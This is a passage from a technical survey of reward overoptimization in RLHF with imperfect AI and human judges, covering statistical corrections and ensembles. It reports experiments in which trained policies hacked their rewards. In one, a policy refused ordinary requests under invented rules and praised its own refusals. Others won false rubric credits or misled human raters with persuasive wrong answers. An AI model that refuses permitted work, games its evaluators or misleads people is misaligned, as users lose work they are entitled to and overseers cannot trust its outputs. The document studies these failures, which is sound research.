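Agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of the outcome here. The 4B judge agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14B judge did, yet of the three, only its policies kept improving by the gold judge's standard. Larger direct judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a similar case in which a judge that works through a checklist is less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trains better policies.

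Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 of the Llama policy's responses and found the same pattern in all of them. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge gave these responses high scores, even after its instructions were rewritten several times to warn against the trick. The last two rows of the table would therefore count as a success only if the gold judge's scores were treated as the truth, as they are in Gao and colleagues' design.

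A second evaluator, GPT-4.1, didn't expose the problem either. In its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline model 89.6 per cent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs learned a related trick and scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts. Both evaluators seem to share weaknesses with the training judge. This is less surprising for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning the training judge had copied, than for GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and used a different format. A rise in a held-out judge's score is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, unless someone also reads the responses.

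*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the evaluator. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers medical and scientific questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and during training an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not. This judge is GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B in the other. To see what the policy is learning, every 25 steps Mahmoud and colleagues take the criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met and count how many all three panel members reject.

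| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the starting policy's answers, medicine and science | 82.9% and 75.8% | 92.1% and 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejects, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejects, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
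| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark | Peaks at 0.293, then loses a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10 per cent of all criteria when it graded the starting policy's medical answers. Among the new credits that training produced, the share that was wrong was several times higher from the first check onwards, because training selects for whatever the judge will accept. GPT-4o-mini typically erred by accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini to about the same extent.

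The percentage of wrong credits could rise without any new exploitation, because a criterion counts as newly credited if the judge rejected it 25 steps earlier, even if the judge had accepted it before that. Once the policy stops improving, criteria that switch back and forth may make up much of the remaining new credits. The decline on HealthBench is better evidence that the policy was getting worse.

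GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising throughout, so a developer watching only those scores would not have known when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They let the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

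The other problem they found was in the rubrics, and a stronger judge did not remove it. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged by the rubric. When it gave an overall judgment without the rubric, it preferred the starting policy on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or other faults.

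The same three models gave opposite verdicts on the same policy, depending on their instructions. The verdict without the rubric is probably closer to what patients or doctors would want, but neither group took part. On individual criteria, the panel's judgments agree with those of human experts about as well as the experts' judgments agree with one another, but this doesn't validate the panel's overall preferences. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller effects could be due to chance differences between runs.

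### Human raters can be misled too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, show why having people score the responses may not be enough to prevent overoptimization. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare whether a response was correct, whether people thought it was, and what training reward it received. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model reads a question about a long passage, picks one of two answers and argues for it. In the other, a model of the same size writes a program.

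People did not label anything during training. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on human judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. This crude rule was a good stand-in for a human rater. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's ratings and 0.49 between actual correctness and human ratings.

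After training, 45 paid evaluators judged the responses without knowing which policy had produced them. They had three minutes per question and ten per program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong responses that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
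| Programs, reward from simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators used all their time on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original ones, so they weren't being careless. The policies had become more persuasive: they invented better evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and their faulty programs often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, correctness improved and the policy's mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than RL itself.

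Human feedback can therefore be overoptimized in two ways. In *AlpacaFarm*, a reward model learned imperfectly from human labels, the policy exploited its errors, and people noticed and liked the policy's outputs less. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people liked the outputs more. Whether that counts as overoptimization depends on what r* stands for. Training worked if r* is the approval of a rater limited to three minutes, but if r* is correctness, human labels contain an oracle error too, and fresh labels from the same raters would have rewarded most of the wrong answers to the questions.

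It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary preference labelling. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers. They were wrong 41 to 43 per cent of the time before training and 48 to 59 per cent after it, where random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. People this close to guessing are easy to push in either direction. Raters would probably be harder to mislead about whether an explanation of why the sky is blue suits a six-year-old, because they can judge most of what matters by reading the explanation.

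### The missing measurement

| Experiment | Source of the labels or scores | New ones during training? | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues | Gold reward model | No | The same gold model |
| Dubois and colleagues | People, a simulated pool or GPT-4 | No | The same kind of annotator; people for some policies |
| Wolf and colleagues | Gold reward model | In each of four iterations | The same gold model |
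| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Judge trained on a gold judge's scores | At every step | The gold judge and GPT-4.1 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | AI judge with a rubric | At every step | Panel of three stronger judges |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward model or simple tests | At every step | People, and the correct answers |

None of these experiments tracks human approval of a policy throughout an online run in which a fixed model supplies the comparisons and the learner keeps refitting its reward model to them. Guo and colleagues' study of online AI feedback comes closest, but its human raters judged only the finished policies, so it could not have detected an earlier peak in approval. We therefore have no measurement of how much of a fall in human approval comes from the labeller's errors and how much from the learner's.

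*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed that adds known biases to an AI judge and records how they trigger reward hacking during training. Because experimenters choose the biases, they know in advance how the judge departs from its original standard. The original judge still has its own errors, which only people can reveal.

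To separate the two sources of error in a real run, an experimenter would need to score each checkpoint with the learner's reward model, the labeller and human raters. The first two scores cost little. For human scores, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate a model on 805 prompts, which gave a standard error of just under two percentage points. At that price, evaluating ten checkpoints from a run with model labels and ten from a matching run with human labels would cost about $4,800. The experimenter would also have to pay for the second run's human labels, which cost $3,000 for the 10,000 instructions in *AlpacaFarm*.

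## Combining model labels with a smaller number of human labels

A developer who can afford a few thousand human labels and a hundred thousand model labels has to decide where to use the human labels, because different uses reduce different errors.

| Use of the human labels | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the proxy oracle on the policy's current responses | The oracle's labels on responses the policy writes now | Oracle error on responses it writes later |
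| Label every comparison, with reward models helping to choose the responses | The number of human labels needed | Estimation error, but no oracle error |
| Audit a random sample of the model's labels | The estimate of a policy's win rate | Errors in the individual labels used for training |
| None, but optimize more cautiously | Protection against the learner's own mistakes | Errors that all the reward models share |

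### Renewing the proxy oracle

A proxy oracle becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the oracle was trained on. The direct remedy is to have experts label the policy's current responses and retrain the oracle on those labels. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests how few expert labels this takes.

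1. They fine-tune Llama-2 7B on about 3,000 example conversations, which gives the starting policy.
2. The policy writes four responses to each of several thousand new prompts.
3. An expert evaluates a small subset of these responses in writing and scores each from 0 to 5.
4. They fine-tune a separate copy of Llama-2 7B on the evaluations, which turns it into a judge.
5. The judge scores the remaining responses, and the best and worst response to each prompt become a training pair for DPO.

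After training on 1,700 expert evaluations, the judge could label about 15,000 pairs, roughly nine times as many. DPO on these pairs improved the policy by a little over 1 per cent on AlpacaEval-2 and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When Chen and colleagues instead built the pairs directly from the expert's scores, the improvement was under 0.1 per cent. Both gains are small, but the difference suggests that scarce human labels are more useful for training a judge than for training the policy directly. This fits Dong and colleagues' conjecture that judging a response is easier than writing one.

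It also matters which responses the expert sees. Nearly all of the example conversations were good, so a judge trained on them would have had few bad responses to learn from. To balance the scores, Chen and colleagues could keep only 200 of the 3,000. The policy's own responses varied much more in quality. Choosing a diverse subset of them, so that every response in the pool was similar to one the expert had evaluated, added another 0.3 to 0.6 per cent on MMLU over choosing at random.

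However, the "expert" in these experiments is a GPT model. The experiments show that a 7-billion-parameter judge can learn some of GPT's preferences from few examples, but it also learns GPT's errors. People would be harder to learn from because they are less consistent, and they charge more for a written evaluation than for a comparison.

Chen and colleagues ran only one round, and one renewal may not be enough. In the earlier example, the proxy oracle overrates a useless response C. Suppose the reference policy writes C only once in 10,000 times and splits the rest about equally between A and B. A sample of 1,700 pairs from that policy will probably contain no C, so the renewed oracle will still overrate it. After training with β = 0.25, the policy writes C about 1 per cent of the time. A second sample of the same size, drawn from the trained policy, would contain about 32 copies of C,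 enough to reveal the error before it does much damage. With a much smaller β, the policy might write little besides C by the time the second sample was drawn. Renewal therefore works best when the policy changes little between samples. Wolf and colleagues found that a policy that has already collapsed may not recover when the labels improve.

### Using imperfect reward models to choose the responses

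Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use existing reward models only to choose which responses people compare. People provide all the labels, so a bad reward model can waste comparisons, but its preferences can't enter the labels.

The method depends on how well data from one policy covers another. Huang and colleagues define the coverage of the optimal policy π* by a policy π as

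Cov = E_{π*}[π*(a|x)/π(a|x)].

The coverage coefficient equals 1 when π and π* are the same and grows when π rarely writes what π* often writes. The larger it is, the more comparisons of π's responses a learner needs to find π*. In the blue-sky example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the better explanation 97 per cent of the time. The reference policy writes it 20 per cent of the time and has a coefficient of about 4.7, while a policy that writes it 90 per cent of the time has a coefficient of 1.06.

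Their main lemma says that a policy with a high value also covers π* well:

Cov ≤ 1 + κ(e^(2R/β)) · [J(π*) − J(π)]/β, where κ(z) = (z − 1)²/(z − 1 − log z).

Here R is the largest possible reward, and all values use the true reward. The KL penalty makes this possible. By the identity from Xiong and colleagues, the shortfall J(π*) − J(π) is β times the KL divergence of π from π*, so if the shortfall is small, π is similar to π* on average. The penalty also lets the learner discard any policy that raises or lowers the probability of some response by a factor of more than e^(R/β) relative to the reference policy, since no such policy can be optimal. The remaining policies can't differ too much on any single response, so for them, similarity on average implies good coverage.

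Without the penalty, the lemma fails. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 0.99. A policy that always writes the second is only 0.01 below the optimum, but its data contain no example of the first, so its coverage coefficient is infinite.

The lemma shows that a good policy is also a good source of data. This removes a common conflict in bandit problems, where the arm that looks best is often not the one the learner would learn most from. But the guarantee can be very weak when β is small. With R = 1, κ is about 9 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. The regret bounds for greedy sampling have the same exponential problem.

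The algorithm, *transfer policy optimization*, starts with W existing reward models of unknown quality and computes the optimal policy for each. It then divides the run into blocks.

1. For a fraction α of each block, it runs an ordinary online algorithm, such as Xie and colleagues'.
2. For the rest of the block, it estimates the value of each reward model's policy from the human labels so far. It adds a bonus that shrinks as the policy gets used, so that an untested policy gets a chance.
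3. It also trains a new policy offline on all the human labels collected so far, and gives this one a deliberately low estimate of its value.
4. Whichever policy has the highest estimate writes one response, the reference policy writes the other, and a person chooses between them.
5. At the end of the run, it trains the final policy offline on all the labels.

The policy in step 3 keeps the imperfect reward models from limiting the learner. Each reward model has a fixed value gap, equal to its regret floor F, and Δ_min is the smallest of these gaps. In early rounds, up to about W²/Δ_min², the regret from steps 2 to 4 is at most on the order of W√t, where W is the number of reward models, and doesn't depend on the complexity of the policy class. With four reward models, the best of which has a floor of 0.07, this stage would last about 3,300 rounds if the hidden constants were 1. Later, the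 offline policy outperforms the reward models' policies, and regret eventually grows as √t whatever the complexity of the class, so the average regret per round goes to zero even though every reward model is wrong.

(Anyone who wants to set α should be careful. The theorem behind these rates uses α = e^(−R/β), which is one round in 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues recommend a larger α if one of the reward models is probably good, but a larger α gives those models fewer rounds, so the advice seems to be the wrong way round.)

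This algorithm requires too much computation for large models because it solves several difficult optimization problems in each block. For experiments, Huang and colleagues use a simpler algorithm that compares policies by win rate. It treats the reward models' policies and the learner's policy as the arms of a bandit, and samples from the one that wins most often against the learner's current policy. Once none of the reward models' policies beats the learner's, the algorithm returns to ordinary online training.

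They tested it for three iterations on one-sentence summaries of news articles. The policy was T5-small, which has under 100 million parameters. The helpers were two larger T5 models and two automatic measures of similarity to an expert summary, ROUGE and BERTScore. The "human" labels came from a reward model that Dong and colleagues had built on Llama 3 8B.

| Opponent | Win rate, iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
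|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO without helpers | 52.1% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Always using ROUGE, the worst helper | 53.1% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Always using the largest T5 model, the best helper | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.6% |

The method beats training without helpers by a modest margin. It does about as well as it would if the best helper were known from the start, which is useful because a developer usually doesn't know which one is best. But the policy is very small and the rater is simulated. The method can reduce the number of comparisons, but a person still has to label each one, so 2,000 human labels can't cover 100,000 pairs.

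### Correcting a win rate with an audit

When a model has to label most of the pairs, a developer can use a small human sample to estimate how far off its labels are. The standard method is *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a judge compares a trained policy with its starting point on many prompts, and people label a random sample of n of those pairs. The corrected win rate is

(judge's win rate on the other pairs) + (average of human label minus judge label on the n audited pairs),

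where a label is 1 if the trained policy wins and 0 if it loses. The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. The result is right on average however biased the judge is, as long as the audited pairs are a random sample.

Suppose the judge's labels give a win rate of 62 per cent. On 500 audited pairs, the judge's win rate is 7 points higher than the human one, so the corrected win rate is 55 per cent. The judge's labels differ from the human labels on 25 per cent of the audited pairs.

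That correction removes the bias, but the estimate is hardly more precise than one from the audit alone. For both figures to hold, the judge must have wrongly given the trained policy a win on 16 per cent of the pairs and a loss on 9 per cent. The difference between the human and judge labels then has a variance of 0.245, compared with 0.2475 for the human labels. So 500 audited pairs plus any number of judge labels give an estimate only as precise as one from about 505 human labels.

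Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a weighted version that does better:

A smaller number of human labels can be combined with a judge's labels to estimate the human win rate. The judge labels every pair, and humans label only an audited subset. The estimate is (human win rate on the audited pairs) + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the audited pairs), where λ sets how much weight the judge's labels get.

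With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. With many unaudited pairs, the best λ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's, which is about 0.51 here. The gain in precision is then the same as if the number of human labels had been multiplied by

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. In the example ρ² is 0.243 and the factor is 1.32, so the 500 audited pairs are worth about 660. An unlimited supply of judge labels has replaced 160 human ones. The standard error of the win rate falls from 2.2 points to 1.9.

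Dorner and colleagues prove that, with a random audit and yes-or-no labels, no other unbiased method can do better unless it makes assumptions about how the judge errs. They also prove the paper's best-known result, that the factor is at most 2 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. For example, if a policy wins 90 per cent of its comparisons, a judge that always declared it the winner would agree with people 90 per cent of the time but give no information about which comparisons the policy lost. A judge that agrees less often than that can't give much information about those losses either.

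The example falls outside this second theorem because the judge's agreement, 75 per cent, is higher than the policy's win rate, 55 per cent. The first limit still applies and is stricter here. If the judge is unbiased and the policy wins half the time, 85 per cent agreement doubles the value of the audit, and 97 per cent multiplies it by ten. The best judge in Yang and colleagues' test agreed with 74 per cent of individual votes on Chatbot Arena, which would multiply the audit's value by about 1.3 under the same conditions.

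Even a perfect judge would face this limit, because some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own randomness. With rewards between 0 and 1, the human oracle's preference probabilities never exceed 73 per cent, so a judge that knew them exactly could increase the value of an audit with one human label per pair by at most 27 per cent. Asking several people about each pair would raise the correlation but use more human labels.

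In Dorner and colleagues' tests on real data, the factor was mostly below two. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, GPT-4's judgments nearly doubled the value of the expert labels for some models, but the factor never reached two. On MMLU, the factor was often much lower, and with yes-or-no labels it exceeded two only when strong models evaluated the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues suggest that tasks where judging is much easier than answering may be an exception.

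In online RLHF, the judge's bias also depends on the policy, so each checkpoint needs its own audit. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case with yes-or-no questions. If each model in a series correctly answers every question the judge would, plus more of the questions the judge gets wrong than the previous model did, the judge's scores rank the models in exactly the wrong order. Online algorithms also choose pairs based on earlier labels, which violates the random sampling that most of these methods assume. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to pairs chosen this way when the goal is to rank models.

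### Surrogate rewards in a bandit

The same correction can guide a learner's choices during a run. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies an ordinary bandit in which each pull of an arm yields a true reward and a model's prediction of it, the *surrogate reward*. The learner also starts with a pool of surrogate rewards for each arm. The algorithm follows the standard rule of pulling the arm whose reward could plausibly be highest given the data so far, but it estimates each arm's average reward with the weighted correction above. This narrows the confidence intervals, so the algorithm stops pulling bad arms sooner.

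Without surrogate rewards, an arm whose average reward is Δ below the best arm's adds about 2σ² log T/Δ to the regret over T rounds when Δ is small, where σ² is the variance of the arm's rewards. Using surrogate rewards multiplies this by 1 − ρ². Ji and colleagues prove that, when rewards are normally distributed, no algorithm that works reliably on all such problems can do better in the long run. At the correlation in the audit example, regret would fall by about a quarter but still grow as log T.

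The surrogate rewards don't have to rank the arms correctly. In one simulation, the arm with the highest true reward had the lowest average surrogate reward, and the algorithm still had less regret than the standard one. The surrogate helps the algorithm estimate how much of a reward was due to luck. In another test, the arms were three commercial language models, the true reward was whether the chosen model answered a batch of exam questions correctly, and the surrogate was whether Llama 3.1 70B answered them correctly. That surrogate is the same for all three arms, so it can't show which one is best. But if Llama did unusually badly on a batch, the questions were probably hard, and the algorithm can adjust for that. The average ρ² was 0.15, and regret fell roughly in proportion.

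Ji and colleagues' learner sees real feedback after every pull and trusts the model only where it can compare the model's predictions with that feedback, whereas a learner with a proxy oracle in online RLHF never sees real feedback. The algorithm also needs to pull each arm repeatedly, but a language model seldom writes the same text twice, and Ji and colleagues leave contextual bandits to future work. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers dueling bandits, using a language model to predict which arm will win, but its learner also sees real feedback in every round, and the method doesn't correct the predictions for bias.

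### Why a corrected average doesn't correct the training labels

Suppose the developer in the audit example wants to train on the judge's labels and knows that the judge favours the trained policy by 7 points. The audit doesn't show which of the unaudited labels are wrong. If the developer changed randomly chosen wins to losses until the win rate fell to 55 per cent, most of the changes would make a correct label wrong, and disagreement with people would rise from 25 to 28 per cent.

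Correcting the judge's rewards instead of its labels doesn't help. Subtracting a constant from the reward of every response the policy writes changes neither the labels nor the optimal policy. A single average of δ also contains no information about how δ varies between responses to the same prompt.

A judge's average bias can miss its errors on individual pairs, most clearly when both responses come from the same policy. Over many such pairs, people prefer the first response half the time, and so does any judge without a position bias. The judge's average bias is therefore zero however badly it misjudges individual pairs, so an audit of average bias would pass even a judge that always chose the more padded response.

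Mixing a few human comparisons with many AI ones in the training data doesn't generally correct the bias either, and may even reinforce it, according to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026). Suppose people rate the padded explanation of the blue sky 0.5 below the better one, and the judge rates it 0.5 above. If people provide 5 per cent of the labels on such pairs, a reward model fitted to the mixture rates the padded explanation 0.45 above the better one, only a twentieth of the way from the judge's rating to the human one.

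A better approach is to correct the training loss. In its simplest form, the loss for a candidate policy is

(loss on the judge's labels, all pairs) + (loss on the human labels − loss on the judge's labels, audited pairs).

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss the policy would have if people had labelled everything. It can also distinguish between candidate policies, which a corrected win rate for a single policy can't. If the judge likes padding and people don't, the correction is larger for policies that favour padding. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* proposes debiased versions of DPO and IPO, and proves that the IPO version is as precise as any method can be with a large mixture of human and AI labels. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a debiasing method from causal inference to models that generate images. It reports much better results than training on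 uncorrected synthetic labels, and results that match or exceed training on human labels alone.

These methods correct the bias in the loss, but they add no information about kinds of comparison that people haven't judged. If padded explanations appear in 1 per cent of pairs, an audit of 500 pairs will include about five of them. People choose the padded explanation 38 per cent of the time, but an estimate from five labels has a standard error of 22 points, which is too large to show reliably whether people like padding. Training then has to rely on labels from other kinds of pairs, which works only if the judge makes similar mistakes there. With a fixed budget, it would make sense to concentrate the human labels on the kinds of response that training is making more common, and to give those labels less weight so that the sample still represents all the pairs.

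### Ensembles and other forms of caution

A developer can also take the labels as they are and optimize the learner's reward model less aggressively. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, test one way to do this. They use Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm in place of people, and train five reward models instead of one on its labels. In some runs they flip a quarter of the labels, to imitate disagreement among human raters. The policy, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, then trains on one of three combined scores:

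- the mean of the five scores,
- the lowest of the five scores (*worst-case optimization*), or
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores (*uncertainty-weighted optimization*).

Suppose a worthless response gets a score of 2 from four of the models and 0 from the fifth. The mean is 1.6, the lowest score is 0, and with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 1.28. This score subtracts a multiple of the variance, where an exploration bonus would add it, so the policy avoids responses on which the ensemble disagrees. An algorithm can combine the two by exploring when it collects labels and being cautious when it trains the final policy. Huang and colleagues' algorithm similarly raises its estimates for untested policies and lowers its estimate for the policy it has trained itself.

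When Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, both cautious scores prevented overoptimization. The final gold score was about 75 per cent higher than with a single reward model when a quarter of the labels were flipped, and about 30 per cent higher when none were. Using the plain mean still led to overoptimization with the flipped labels. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, but stopping it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy ended up with a clearly lower gold score.

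These results are from an early study with small models. The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the ensemble could only have reduced the harm from estimation error. In Wolf and colleagues' later runs with repeated labelling, ensembles at best performed almost as well as pooling the labels from all rounds.

Worst-case optimization works as long as at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overrate the response. Coste and colleagues trained their five models from the same starting model on the same labels, varying only the random initial values of the last layer and the order of the data. If the labeller overrates padding, all five learn to overrate it. They all give the worthless response a 2, so the variance is zero and all three combined scores are 2.

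In the earlier example with sixteen candidates, errors with a variance of 1 lowered the average true quality of the chosen response from 1.77 to 1.25. Suppose half of this variance is common to all members of an ensemble and the other half is independent. Averaging five members raises the true quality to 1.40, but even infinitely many members would raise it only to 1.44, because averaging does not remove the shared error. Members trained on data from different labellers would share less of their error, but different models often make the same mistakes, as *LLMAdBench* found when it pooled eight judges.

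A stronger KL penalty protects against shared errors by limiting how far the policy can move towards any response, overrated or not, but this also limits the benefit. In the original three-response example, where the reference policy writes C 2 per cent of the time, no choice of β raises the average true reward by more than about 0.024. Accurate labels would have raised it by 0.205 at β = 0.25. The penalty prevents most of the harm but loses nearly nine tenths of that possible gain.

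Early stopping involves a similar trade-off, and the developer also has to know when to stop. The proxy reward is no guide, because it keeps rising even after human approval starts to fall. The corrected win rate is useful here because choosing between checkpoints requires only an average for each. With 500 audited pairs per checkpoint and the judge from the audit example, the difference between two checkpoints' win rates has a standard error of about 2.7 points. That is small enough to detect a ten-point fall in human approval, but reliably detecting a three-point fall would require several thousand human labels per checkpoint.
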